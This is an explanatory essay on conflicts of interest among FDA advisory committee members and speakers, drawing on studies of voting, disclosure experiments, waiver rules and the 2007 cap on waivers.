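Members with industry ties decided the result of a joint meeting of two FDA committees in February 2005. The committees were considering Vioxx, Celebrex and Bextra, painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Merck had withdrawn Vioxx a few months earlier because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The panel had to say whether Vioxx could return to the market and whether Pfizer's Celebrex and Bextra should stay on it.

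The panel supported Bextra by 17 votes to 13, with two abstentions, and Vioxx by 17 to 15. The New York Times later found that ten of the 32 voters had ties to drug companies, most of them to Pfizer. Lurie and colleagues report that without the conflicted members, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

The ten members with ties cast 30 votes on the three drugs, and 93% of those votes, or 28, were favourable, so at least eight of the ten must have supported each drug. Without these ten members, Bextra would have had at most nine votes in favour and at least eleven against, and Vioxx at most nine in favour and at least thirteen against.

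Bias could change the result of the meeting because opinion was closely divided, nearly a third of the voters had financial ties, and almost all of those with ties voted the same way. Without their votes the result would have been different, whether or not the money had changed their minds.

The majority for Vioxx depended on how the FDA treated conditional answers as well as on who was voting. Members voted aloud, and some attached conditions. Urfalino and Costa found that four of the 17 votes for Vioxx actually supported something else, such as approval at a lower dose or "only for children". Setting those four aside leaves 13 votes in favour and 15 against. Bextra would still have led 14 to 13 with three conditional votes set aside.

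The FDA did not follow the panel on either drug. Within weeks it asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, and it did not encourage Merck to bring Vioxx back.

The three recount studies covered only meetings about particular companies' products, so they should not reassure a regulator about meetings like this one, which the FDA had classified as general. In Lurie and colleagues' data, members had a disclosed tie in 34% of their appearances at general meetings, compared with 23% at product meetings. The public also knew less about ties at general meetings, because the FDA's 2002 disclosure guidance did not apply to those meetings.

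### Votes that influence other votes

Removing a member's vote does not remove her influence on her colleagues. Suppose eleven members vote aloud on a drug, one after another. Without any outside influence, three would vote yes and eight, including the first voter, would vote no. But a conflict of interest leads the first voter to vote yes, and two undecided colleagues follow her. The panel supports the drug 6–5. Removing her vote changes the count to 5–5, but if she had voted honestly, the panel would have rejected the drug 8–3.

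FDA panels voted aloud in turn until July 2007. The agency then told members to vote simultaneously, at first by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons, and to explain their votes afterwards. It worried that early votes could create "momentum", especially in front of a passionate audience.

Voting in turn also made members unequally responsible for the result. At a 2001 meeting on the arthritis drug Kineret, one of the last voters said the count was already 5–2, so his vote would not "swing the balance". Transcripts can't show how often members silently changed their minds after hearing others, but Urfalino and Costa found a few who changed their votes openly. The largest change came at the painkiller meeting. A member complained about the number of abstentions on Bextra, the panel voted on it again, and ten members changed their votes.

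In Urfalino and Costa's sample, the share of votes that were unanimous fell from 45% to 36% after the reform. But the share with majorities of at least 75%, including unanimous votes, stayed about the same, going from 69% to 71%. If members had been following one another before the reform, this mostly turned large majorities into unanimous ones, which would not have changed many results.

### How many members follow earlier votes

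A fall in unanimity does not prove that members had been following one another, because the drugs and the members also changed over the years. Newham and Midjord tried to isolate the effect, which economists call herding, with a statistical model of 10,466 individual votes.

In the model, each member forms a private, possibly mistaken view of whether the drug deserves a yes. Some members vote on that view alone, while others also treat earlier votes as evidence. When members vote simultaneously, they can't see one another's votes, so their rate of agreement serves as a baseline. Any agreement above that baseline when members vote aloud in turn is a sign of herding.

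Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Most never needed to, because their colleagues agreed with them. About 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, which members would have cast differently without hearing the others. That is roughly one vote per question on an eleven-member panel.

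Following a colleague can be reasonable. The model implies that a member's private view is wrong about 20% of the time. Suppose a member thinks there is a 40% chance that a drug deserves approval, and then hears a yes from a colleague whose judgment is right 80% of the time. That colleague is four times as likely to vote yes on a good drug as on a bad one, so the member's odds quadruple from 40/60 to 160/60. She now thinks there is a 73% chance that the drug deserves approval, and she votes yes.

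If the colleague would have voted yes whatever the evidence, though, that vote contained no information and the member should have stayed at 40%. If she doesn't know about the bias, she will give the vote too much weight and vote yes too, so the bias affects two votes instead of one.

In the main version of the model, 55% of temporary members took earlier votes into account, compared with 38% of standing members. Herding may therefore have deprived panels of some of the independent expertise that temporary members were meant to add. Members with conflict waivers were also more likely to take earlier votes into account, by about 16 percentage points. This fits poorly with the idea that members with conflicts led the others, although the others could still have followed a conflicted member who voted first.

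### Influence during the discussion

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 FDA meetings from 1999 to 2016, offers a different explanation for the fall in unanimity. It argues that members who must vote before hearing their colleagues' votes have more reason to question those colleagues beforehand.

The researchers used software to map the words in each transcript by meaning, with related words close together, and measured how widely each discussion ranged. After the reform, discussions became broader, members asked one another more questions, and speaking time became more equal. The broader discussion accounted for about 52% of the fall in unanimity. Once the researchers adjusted for breadth, the remaining effect of the voting method was no longer statistically significant.

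That weakens the case for herding but does not rule it out, because the remaining estimate is also compatible with a sizeable effect. Every committee changed its voting method at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and Congress tightened the conflict rules later that year. The researchers did account for the total value of members' disclosed conflicts. Panels with larger conflicts had broader discussions, perhaps because the FDA gave waivers to people with unusual knowledge.

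The study also reports that panels made fewer mistakes after the reform. Among drugs that a panel recommended and the FDA approved, 8.6% of those voted on under the old method later left the market for reasons of safety or effectiveness, compared with 3.4% under the new one. Those percentages represent only six and five drugs, so the difference could be due to chance. Problems with the newer drugs had also had less time to emerge.

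Simultaneous voting can't prevent a conflicted member from persuading her colleagues before the vote. On the evenly divided panel of eleven, a member whose bias raises her own chance of voting yes from 50% to 83% raises the chance of a yes majority by about 8 percentage points. If she also raises each colleague's chance of voting yes by just over 3 points, that adds about 8 more. Persuasion too slight for anyone to notice can therefore matter as much as the bias in her own vote, and recounting the votes without hers would not reveal it.

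Ackerley and colleagues reviewed meeting transcripts and found no evidence that members with competitor ties had talked their colleagues into unanimous votes. But transcripts might not reveal such influence, because a persuasive argument looks the same whether or not a tie motivated it. If the argument is sound, hearing it may even help the panel.

There is some evidence that speaking order matters. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined divided votes by the FDA's panel on heart and circulatory devices. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to be in the minority, even when everyone voted simultaneously. Early speakers may shape the majority's opinion, leaving later speakers less chance to change it. This explanation is more likely than later speakers following the majority, which would have put them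 in the minority less often.

This evidence comes from a single panel, but acting on it would take little effort. A committee's chair and its executive secretary, an FDA official, draw up the seating plan together. They could arrange for members with ties to speak last, which would keep their knowledge in the discussion while letting the others state their views first.

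## Requiring members and speakers to disclose

A chair must know which members have ties before she can ask them to speak last. Members disclose their interests to the FDA on confidential forms, and the agency then makes some of that information public.

Disclosure to the agency lets its staff exclude a member, find a replacement or grant a waiver before the meeting. Public disclosure lets outsiders judge whether the agency chose well. *Comments on the Disclosure of Conflicts of Interest for Participants in FDA Advisory Committees*, by Sasich and Wolfe of Public Citizen, calls this one of the major purposes of public disclosure. Public disclosure might also warn listeners to be cautious about a member's opinion, or discourage experts from taking money they would have to announce, but the evidence for those two effects is mixed.

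### What the FDA publishes

When the FDA grants a waiver for a financial conflict, it must post a notice on its website at least 15 days before the meeting. If it learns of the interest less than 30 days before the meeting, it can post the notice as late as the day of the meeting. Under *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, the notice must give the type, nature and magnitude of the interest and the agency's reasons for the waiver.

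FDA's *Public Availability of Advisory Committee Members' Financial Interest Information and Waivers* (2014) includes a template for disclosing a member's financial interests. It lists the kind of interest (such as shares or consulting), the company's name, whether the company is the sponsor or a competitor, and a dollar range such as $10,001–25,000. Members must agree to publication before they can take part. The agency may leave out a company's name if it would reveal confidential business information. For the January 2025 meeting on an injection for leg pain, the agency posted the waiver 18 days ahead, and an official announced it again at the start of the meeting.

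The FDA does not publish appearance authorizations. Officials told GAO that government ethics rules generally prohibit publishing them because the information in members' financial disclosure reports is confidential. A separate rule requires agencies to release waivers but not authorizations.

As a result, the public probably learns of fewer than half the cases in which the FDA's drug centre knowingly admits a member with a conflict or an appearance issue. According to GAO, the centre granted 87 appearance authorizations in fiscal years 2018 to 2024. Its committees received 51 waivers between June 2018 and the end of fiscal year 2024, a period that starts eight months later.

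Lurie (2024) argued in *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH* that the FDA should publish the authorizations, partly because outsiders who discover an authorized relationship often report it as a hidden conflict. Congress has already exempted waivers from the confidentiality rules and could do the same for authorizations.

Lurie also wants the agency to explain why it excludes people. He said that judging the system only by its waivers overlooks the people it keeps out. Apart from the opioid meetings, the drug centre's committees had 123 recusals in the period when they received those 51 waivers, but the public usually doesn't learn what the conflicts were.

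### What changed in 2002

Before 2002, the official who opened an FDA advisory panel meeting typically announced that a member had a waiver and gave no details. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Conflicts of Interest of Members of FDA Advisory Panels* had advised that the FDA could not waive a conflict until the member disclosed it publicly, but had wide discretion over how much detail to require. In January 2002 the FDA issued draft guidance that called for disclosing the type of interest, its approximate value, and whether it was in the sponsor or a competitor. The guidance applied only to meetings about specific products.

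Lurie and colleagues measured the effect in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*. At product meetings after the change, the official gave each of these three details for at least 94% of members' interests, a large increase. But the official named the competitor for only 1% of interests, down from 54%, because the guidance did not require it. The FDA seems to have treated the minimum requirements as a complete list. The 2014 template corrects this for waivers by calling for the company's name.

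The guidance had little effect on how often members had conflicts or how often the FDA excluded them. This is unsurprising, since members already reported their interests to the agency and the guidance mainly changed what the audience heard. The result suggests that publicity alone did not lead many experts to give up their ties. But the study covered only three years after the change and counted only the interests that the FDA announced, so it could have missed changes in members' actual ties.

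Members did not seem to object to publicity either. In a 2001 FDA survey, more than three-quarters of them supported disclosing more than the agency then did in each of six financial categories.

### Experiments in which disclosure made advice worse

Disclosure can also change the advice itself. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with 147 students and six jars of coins. The students acting as advisers could examine each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. The others, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Each estimator read an adviser's written suggestion, then guessed the jar's value.

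Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate, while the other advisers earned more when the estimators guessed too high. Half of the conflicted advisers' reports disclosed this incentive. The jars held $18.16 on average, and Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives these results:

| Average per round | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
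|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Conflicted advisers raised their suggestions by another $4.00 when their conflicts were disclosed. The estimators' guesses rose by only $1.33, so they discounted about two-thirds of the extra exaggeration, but their errors still grew significantly. Their earnings also fell, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

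The average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right, even though the errors were larger. Students tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice happened to move the average towards the correct amount. But individual guesses were often far too high or too low.

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes a second experiment, which used a task that people understood better. Advisers who knew recent local sale prices helped others estimate what four houses in Pittsburgh had sold for. The true average was about $190,000. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 on average when their incentive was secret and $255,394 when they had to disclose it. Estimators again earned less when advisers disclosed their incentive.

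The researchers suggest that advisers might exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount the advice and try to compensate. Advisers may also feel that a warning makes it fair to mislead people. A follow-up study supported this second explanation, as participants judged deliberately misleading advice to be less unethical if a disclosure came first. The evidence for compensation was less clear, because some advisers toned down their advice to avoid seeming biased.

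Listeners find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Warning the students that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down had no significant effect.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make bad advice harder to refuse. In one experiment in *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), people chose between two prize draws, and their adviser gained only if they picked the worse one. Among those who received bad advice, 52% followed it when the adviser did not disclose the conflict, and 81% when the adviser did. Disclosure made people trust the adviser less, but they felt that refusing would be uncomfortable. The pressure to comply was weaker when they could choose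 in private, had time to think, or learned of the conflict secretly from someone else.

### When disclosure helps

None of these advisers could avoid their conflicts. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) compared such advisers with others who could refuse the conflict. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in. The people they advised saw only a small corner of the grid and earned $5 if their estimate was within ten dots of the true number. In the first experiment, every adviser earned more if that estimate was too high. In the second, advisers could choose to be rewarded for accuracy instead.

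| | No disclosure | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflict unavoidable** | | |
| Average exaggeration | 29 dots | 92 dots |
| Accurate estimates | 27.5% | 13.0% |
| **Conflict avoidable** | | |
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 63% | 33% |
| Average exaggeration | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| Accurate estimates | 14% | 35% |

Disclosure helped when advisers could refuse the conflict, because more of them refused it. The same pattern appeared in a third experiment with 248 advisers, in which 39% accepted the conflict without disclosure and 16% accepted it with mandatory disclosure. When disclosure was voluntary, 23% accepted the conflict. In that version, the people being advised learned if their adviser had chosen not to disclose, so silence looked suspicious.

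The effect of disclosure may also depend on professional norms. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce bias when advisers see their role as putting clients first, and increase it when they think self-interest is normal. Other researchers have reported that disclosure helps when listeners get many rounds of feedback or can punish biased advisers.

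Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the encouraging results apply to medicine. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A doctor who sincerely overrates a drug may not think her advice needs correcting, and her listeners may see no reason to discount it.

### How far the experiments apply to panels

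Disclosure should do less harm on an FDA panel than in these experiments. A member votes yes or no, so she can't inflate her vote as an adviser can inflate a price, although she could argue more forcefully in the discussion. The officials receiving the advice have studied the same data for months, and they also hear from members without ties. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also heard from an unconflicted adviser. But this seemed to work only when people received both opinions at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased, and bias is rarely that obvious on a panel.

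The social pressure could affect other panel members more than it affects officials. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, recommends involving an outside party in disclosure, and the FDA already has an official read the statement aloud. But the member and her colleagues all hear it, so a colleague who then challenges her argument may worry about seeming to accuse her of corruption.

Whether disclosure deters conflicts depends on when experts learn they will have to disclose. A standing member at the start of a four-year term can sell her shares or turn down new consulting work, but a temporary member invited a few weeks before a meeting can't undo a contract that ended four months ago. An agency that wants disclosure to discourage ties should explain the rules when it recruits members, well before it checks them for a particular meeting.

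Ackerley and colleagues examined records of real votes and found no sign that members with publicly announced ties to the sponsor favoured its product. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows how the same members would have voted if the FDA had kept their ties secret.

The experiments are a good reason not to rely on disclosure to fix a conflict of interest. Members and speakers should still disclose their conflicts, because outsiders need the information to judge the agency's decisions, even if hearing it does not improve any member's vote.

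### Speakers who don't vote

People who speak at the public hearing do not have to disclose anything, though the FDA encourages them to. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings* describes a study of 1,481 testimonies at 161 drug committee meetings from 2015 to 2023. Speakers reported a conflict in 43% of the testimonies, usually money from a drug company to them or their organisation. 82% of speakers supported approval, and those who reported a conflict were 11% more likely to support it than those who did not report one.

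The systematic review by Gentilini and colleagues found a stronger association than the Mass General Brigham figures show, but much of the apparent difference comes from the measure. The review reports odds ratios for favourable testimony between 3.0 and 6.1. The Mass General Brigham figures imply that about 78% of speakers without a reported conflict supported the drug, compared with 87% of those with one, an odds ratio of about 1.8. If 78% of speakers without conflicts support a drug, an odds ratio of 3.0 would mean that about 91% of speakers with conflicts support it, and an odds ratio of 6.1 would mean about 96%.

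The review also found that 25% of public speakers disclosed financial conflicts, compared with 43% in the later study. Speakers may have become more willing to report conflicts, so the increase does not prove that conflicts have become more common. In Lurie and colleagues' data from 2001 to 2004, 59% of speakers made a disclosure statement, including statements that they had no conflict. At 17 meetings on opioids and other pain treatments between 2018 and 2025, GAO counted such statements in 109 of 137 presentations, or 80%.

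Speakers' ties are also more directly connected to the product under review. Lurie and colleagues found that 89% of speakers' disclosed interests were in the sponsor, compared with about a fifth of members' interests. In 47 cases, a sponsor paid for a speaker's flight.

Paying for travel can distort a hearing even if it changes nobody's opinion. Suppose 100 of the 500 patients in a trial improve greatly, and the company brings ten of them to the meeting. All ten may disclose the payment and sincerely describe how the drug helped them, but the panel still hears nothing from the 400 who did not improve greatly. In the Mass General Brigham study, 99% of the patients and relatives with personal experience of the drug supported approval. The researchers therefore recommend that the FDA make disclosure mandatory and also seek out a wider range of speakers. Their study did not test whether testimony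 changes votes.

The FDA has more control over guest speakers, whom it invites to present scientific information. It requires them to report their interests on a form similar to the members'. If it finds a conflict, it can withdraw the invitation or let the guest speak without a formal waiver, provided the guest acknowledges the interest at the meeting. GAO found that 15 of the 22 guest speakers at the same 17 meetings made disclosure statements. The agency has not published how it decides which guests may speak, and GAO recommended that it do so. A guest whose presentation persuades several members can affect the result more than any one of them, though the lighter rules make sense if the only concern is who votes.

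### Checking disclosures against other records

The FDA relies on members' own reports because it considers other sources unreliable or not directly relevant. Lurie asked in 2024 whether the agency routinely consulted Open Payments, since its draft guidance on appearance issues did not mention the database. Officials' later statements to GAO indicate that the agency does not.

The agency's concern about reliability is reasonable. Research money listed under a doctor's name may have gone to a university, as Jonathan Halperin said his did. A payment may also concern a product unrelated to the meeting. Because the database covers payments to doctors, it would not include a statistician's consulting fees or a drug company's donation to a patient representative's charity. The Mass General Brigham researchers suggest checking organisations' tax filings.

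A payments database can be useful even if it isn't accurate enough to disqualify someone. FDA staff could compare it with a member's disclosure form and ask her about any relevant payment missing from the form. She might explain that the entry was wrong, that the money went to her university, or that she had forgotten it. Staff would then decide as they do now, but with more information and a record of her answer. If the search found nothing, she could still have ties.

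The workload would be modest. GAO's figures imply that the drug centre's committees send roughly 480 meeting invitations a year. If each check took an hour, one employee could do the work in about three months. The FDA could start with doctors at meetings about specific products, where Open Payments is most likely to be informative.

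## Excluding members and granting waivers

When a member has a conflict of interest, FDA staff can recuse her from the meeting, with or without finding a replacement, or seek a waiver that lets her take part.

FDA staff have to decide quickly. The agency schedules a meeting about two months ahead and posts any waivers two to three weeks before it, according to the Searle Civil Justice Institute. That leaves little more than a month to collect members' forms, rule on their interests and fill any empty seats. If staff discover a conflict late, they may have no time to look for a replacement, in which case they must either leave the seat empty or grant a waiver.

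According to GAO, the FDA's ethics office identifies conflicts on drug committees, then decides with staff from the drug centre whether to seek a waiver. The drug centre also chooses what expertise the meeting needs, so the people who want a particular expert on the panel have a say in whether her conflict should exclude her.

### Two tests for a waiver

Section 208, the criminal law on financial conflicts, allows a waiver on either of two grounds:

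- **Insubstantial interest:** the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the member's work.
- **Greater need:** the need for the member's services outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest.

The first test applies to regular government employees and the second to special government employees, who fill most panel seats. In practice, the FDA may cite both grounds, as it did in January 2025 for the member with shares in two rival firms.

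The tests can lead to different results. A statistician's small holding in the sponsor may be insubstantial, but the panel hardly needs her if ten equally good statisticians have no holding. A specialist in a rare disease may have a $40,000 consulting contract, which nobody would call insubstantial, but the need for her could justify a waiver if nobody else in the country has equal expertise.

When staff weigh the need for a member against the member's conflict, they may consider the type and value of the interest, how much the meeting could affect it, and how hard it would be to find a similar expert. The regulation does not list how close the vote is likely to be as a factor, although an interest such as a contract poses a greater risk when the vote is close.

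The FDA can also grant a limited waiver, which lets a member join the discussion but not vote. The panel keeps the member's knowledge, but the member can still persuade others. Zuckerman, who runs a health think tank and has attended dozens of meetings, argues in *FDA Panels* that this influence matters. She noticed that members with ties to the company often talked more than their colleagues, many of whom said nothing until they had to explain their votes. She accepts that the members with ties may have talked more because they knew more.

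### The ten-step procedure the FDA withdrew

The FDA (2008) published its method for making these decisions in *Procedures for Determining Conflict of Interest and Eligibility for Participation in FDA Advisory Committees*. Staff worked through ten questions in order:

1. Does the meeting concern particular companies or products, or an identifiable group of them?
2. Could it directly and predictably affect any organisation's finances?
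3. Which products and organisations might it affect?
4. Does the member have a financial interest in any of them, either personally or through her family, business partners or employer?
5. Would the meeting directly and predictably affect that interest?
6. Does the interest remain disqualifying after staff apply the government-wide exemptions, such as the one for diversified mutual funds?
7. Is it one of the interests for which the FDA never grants a waiver?
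8. Do the disqualifying interests of the member, her spouse and her minor children total $50,000 or less?
9. Does the committee need her for essential expertise?
10. Does she pass the legal test for a waiver?

If the answer at step 1, 2, 4, 5 or 6 was "no", the member could take part without a waiver. She could be excluded at any of steps 7 to 10. A final check, added after the ten steps, was whether another waiver would exceed an annual limit set by Congress.

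Step 7 mainly excluded people who would be judging their own research or a direct rival to it. A member could not get a waiver if she was leading a company-funded study of the product under review, or of another company's product for the same use. Nor could a department head get one if her department was running such a study and she drew salary from the study, helped design it or reviewed its data.

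Step 8 counted only one year of any continuing income. In the FDA's example, a five-year consulting contract worth $100,000 counted as $20,000. If the consultant's husband also owned $25,000 of the sponsor's shares, the total would be $45,000 and she could go on to step 9. If he owned $31,000 of shares, she would be over the limit, and only the head of the FDA could make an exception.

Money that went to the member's employer did not count toward the $50,000 limit. If a competitor gave her university $300,000 for a colleague's study of a rival drug, the grant would be a disqualifying interest but would add nothing to the total at step 8. The limit therefore capped how much a member's household could gain or lose, and staff at the later steps had to judge her dependence on a well-funded department.

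For step 9, staff usually had to document a search for an equally qualified person with fewer conflicts. Losing the member had to be more than an inconvenience, but she did not have to be irreplaceable. This was stricter than section 208, which requires no such search.

The FDA withdrew the procedure in 2019, intending to update it for a law passed in 2012. Officials told GAO in July 2025 that they had drafted a replacement, which was still under internal review in March 2026. GAO recommended that the agency set a date for publishing the replacement and post its current method in the meantime, and the health department agreed. Until then, companies and patient groups can read the reasons for an individual waiver but cannot check whether staff would treat the next member with the same interest the same way.

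### How often the FDA recuses and waives

GAO counted the results for 17 of the FDA's drug committees from June 2018 to September 2024, leaving out the meetings of the committees that review opioids. The committees in this table show how much the balance varied:

| Committee | Invitations | Recusals | Waivers | Waivers as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 673 | 57 | 24 | 30% |
| Antimicrobial drugs | 416 | 15 | 6 | 29% |
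| Pulmonary and allergy drugs | 154 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Gastrointestinal drugs | 104 | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| Pharmacy compounding | 82 | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| All 17 committees | 2,566 | 123 | 51 | 29% |

Only about 5% of invitations ended in a recusal and 2% in a waiver.

The cancer committee received about a quarter of the invitations but had nearly half of the recusals and waivers because cancer specialists had more conflicts. The FDA granted waivers in 30% of the committee's cases, almost exactly the average, so the committee's large share does not show that the agency was more lenient with cancer specialists. The percentages for the smaller committees are based on ten cases or fewer, so they are weak evidence about policy.

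The recusals include members who chose to withdraw, but not experts whom the FDA never invited because staff already knew about their ties. These figures therefore probably understate how many people the rules keep out.

Waivers used to be much more common. In an earlier audit, GAO examined 83 meetings of the FDA's drug, device and biological product committees in 2004 and 2006. About 16% of participants had a waiver or an appearance authorisation, and 49 of the meetings included at least one such person. For the drug centre's committees since 2018, waivers and appearance authorisations together have made up roughly 5% of invitations.

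### The cap on waivers and its repeal

Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act in 2007, after several years of criticism over conflicts of interest on panels. Starting that October, the Act capped waivers as a share of the people attending meetings. The cap started at 95% of the 2007 rate and fell each year until it reached 75% in 2012. The Searle Civil Justice Institute puts the final cap at 13% of participants, which implies a 2007 rate of about 17%.

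The law therefore required the FDA to cut its waiver rate by a quarter over five years. The share of product meetings that included a voting member with a conflict of interest fell much further, from at least 70% before 2008 to 3% in 2010.

The cap cannot explain a fall of that size, because the FDA had never reached it, Susan Wood, a former FDA official, and Jillian Mador found, according to Medical Xpress' *Conflict-of-interest restrictions needed to ensure strong FDA review, analysis suggests* (2013). The agency's own policies were stricter than the law. They halved the previous dollar limit to $50,000 and applied the essential expertise test to every waiver. In April 2010 Margaret Hamburg, then head of the FDA, told staff to "search far and wide" for experts without conflicts and to explain in each waiver request why they had not found one.

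Drug companies complained that the restrictions delayed reviews and made panels hard to fill. A coalition of 80 patient groups asked Congress to relax the restrictions, and the director of the FDA's drug centre said it had become difficult to find experienced people for highly technical subjects. Congress removed the cap in 2012.

Wood and Mador disagreed with the repeal. They found no sign that the restrictions had slowed the FDA's work, and concluded that plenty of qualified scientists had no industry ties. Their evidence is stronger against the complaint about delay than against the complaint about quality, because an agency can stay under a cap and keep to its timetable by appointing people who know less about the subject.

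Waivers did not become common again after Congress repealed the cap on them. In each fiscal year from 2015 to 2024, between zero and almost 4% of participants had one, well below the old limit of 13%. If the cap had been keeping conflicted experts off the panels, waivers should have risen after its repeal. The FDA's own reluctance to grant waivers seems to have mattered more than the cap.

### Did excluding experts lead to more votes for approval?

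In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec use the 2007 Act to study what happens when an agency excludes members with conflicts. They report that after the Act, the average expertise of panel members fell sharply and members voted for approval more often. If the exclusions caused both changes, the policy made panels more lenient, although it was meant to prevent leniency.

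Their results on ties and votes before that point are mixed. Members with ties were slightly more likely to vote for approval on the FDA's narrow measure of conflicts, but significantly less likely to on a broader measure. An earlier version of the paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, reported little significant evidence that members voted in their financial interests, so the weak positive result may depend on how the researchers analysed the votes.

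The two measures can point in opposite directions even for the same set of votes. Here is an invented example with 100 votes:

| Members | Votes | For approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ties that count on the narrow measure | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Ties that count only on the broad measure | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| No ties | 70 | 45 (64%) |

On the narrow measure, 70% of tied members vote yes, compared with 61% of the others. On the broad measure, the figures are 57% and 64%. Ties seem to favour approval only if the members in the middle row are counted as untied.

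Removing the members with waivers should have changed the approval rate very little. In the Searle Civil Justice Institute's data for 1997 to 2012, experts with waivers cast 64.2% of their votes for approval and other experts 62.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members with waivers made up about 23% of voters before 2008. If experts without waivers had taken those seats and voted for approval at their usual rate, the overall approval rate would have fallen by about 0.4 percentage points, so an increase must have another cause.

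Excluding members may reduce a panel's expertise. Golec and Cooper suggest that less expert members may misinterpret the data and support drugs that do not deserve it. They cite a stock analyst at Goldman Sachs who thought some members were less qualified after the Act. According to Zuckerman, the institute that published their earlier reports got its funding from a former head of the drug company G.D. Searle. This is a reason to look for independent evidence, though it does not make the argument wrong.

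Another possibility is that the panels were reviewing different drugs. The same Act required the FDA to consult a panel on any drug with a new active ingredient, or explain in writing why it had not. Previously the agency could choose whether to consult one. In 2008, 2009 and 2010 panel members cast 725, 658 and 547 votes on products, about twice as many as in a typical year.

If the FDA had mainly been sending difficult cases to its panels, the new rule would have added easier ones. Suppose panels used to review 20 doubtful drugs a year, with 55% of votes in favour. Adding ten drugs that were more promising, with 85% in favour, would raise the overall figure to 65% even if members judged drugs just as before. Extra meetings also need extra members, so average expertise could have fallen even if the FDA had excluded nobody.

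The switch to simultaneous voting came at about the same time. The FDA (2008) formalised it in *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings*, one of four documents it issued on 4 August 2008. Of the other three, two covered conflicts and waivers and one covered when to consult a panel (McGuireWoods, *New FDA Advisory Committee Guidelines*, 2008).

Comparing committees would help separate the effects of these changes. In Lurie and colleagues' data from before the Act, ties were about five times as common on the anaesthetic drugs committee as on the reproductive health committee. If excluding tied members raised support for drugs, support should have risen much more on the anaesthetic drugs committee. Both committees changed their voting method at the same time, so the new method could not have caused such a difference. Researchers would still need to account for differences in the drugs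 each committee reviewed.

The fall in expertise is easier to believe than the effect on approvals, because there is separate evidence that members with waivers had stronger research records than their colleagues.

### The attempt to design panels without conflicts

That evidence comes from a study the FDA commissioned just before the Act took effect, *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007). The study examined 124 standing members, 32 of whom had received waivers, at 16 meetings. It scored each member on years of experience, years of clinical experience, number of publications and H-index. An H-index of 30 means that 30 of a researcher's publications have each been cited at least 30 times.

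To combine the measures, they converted each one to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (member's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

A member's expertise index is the average of four scores. One member had 24 years of experience, all of it clinical, 296 publications and an H-index of 32. Experience in the sample ranged from 10 to 48 years, so her first score was (24 − 10) / (48 − 10) = 0.37. Her other three scores were 0.50, 0.41 and 0.41, so her index was 0.42.

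Members with waivers averaged 0.40 and the others 0.31, a statistically significant difference. Members with waivers also averaged 233 publications, compared with 149 for the others. But among those with waivers, the more expert members did not have larger conflicts. The median value of the conflicts was $14,500.

The index measures the length of a member's career and the number of publications, which are only part of what a panel needs. A member can have hundreds of publications and know little about the drug under review. Zuckerman complains that many panel members do not understand statistics, which the index would not show.

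Ackerley and colleagues then looked for replacements for the 17 members who had waivers at the four meetings with the most waivers. They searched publication databases for specialists in the same fields and found 70 candidates, whose average index was 0.54. The search took about 88 hours, or about five hours per seat. The average index is high partly because they looked for people with long publication lists.

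FDA staff then checked whether the candidates had declared industry ties in their journal articles. They ran the same check on the 17 existing members, all of whom were known to have conflicts:

| Result of the search | Existing members | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Direct financial ties | 11 | 32 |
| Indirect ties, such as company grants | 2 | 5 |
| Statement of no conflicts | 3 | 30 |
| No information | 1 | 3 |

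Going by their declarations, the 30 candidates without conflicts could fill every seat except one in pharmacology. But three of the 17 existing members had also declared no conflicts. If the search missed conflicts among the candidates at the same rate, about eight or nine of the 30 would have had one, leaving just over 20 people for 17 seats in several fields. Nobody had asked the candidates whether they would serve.

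The study called the prospect of conflict-free panels "speculative", which was fair given how few candidates were left. Its warning that the extra screening would be expensive and could delay decisions is less convincing. Two weeks of one person's time is little to spend on a decision about a major drug, even if interviews and formal screening took several times as long.

By 2010 the FDA had largely shown that it could fill panels without waivers. That year, 97% of its product meetings on drugs and biological products had no voting member with a waiver, even though it was holding more meetings than usual. Some committees, such as the one on reproductive health, had needed few conflicted members even before the Act. The quality of the replacements remains in dispute.

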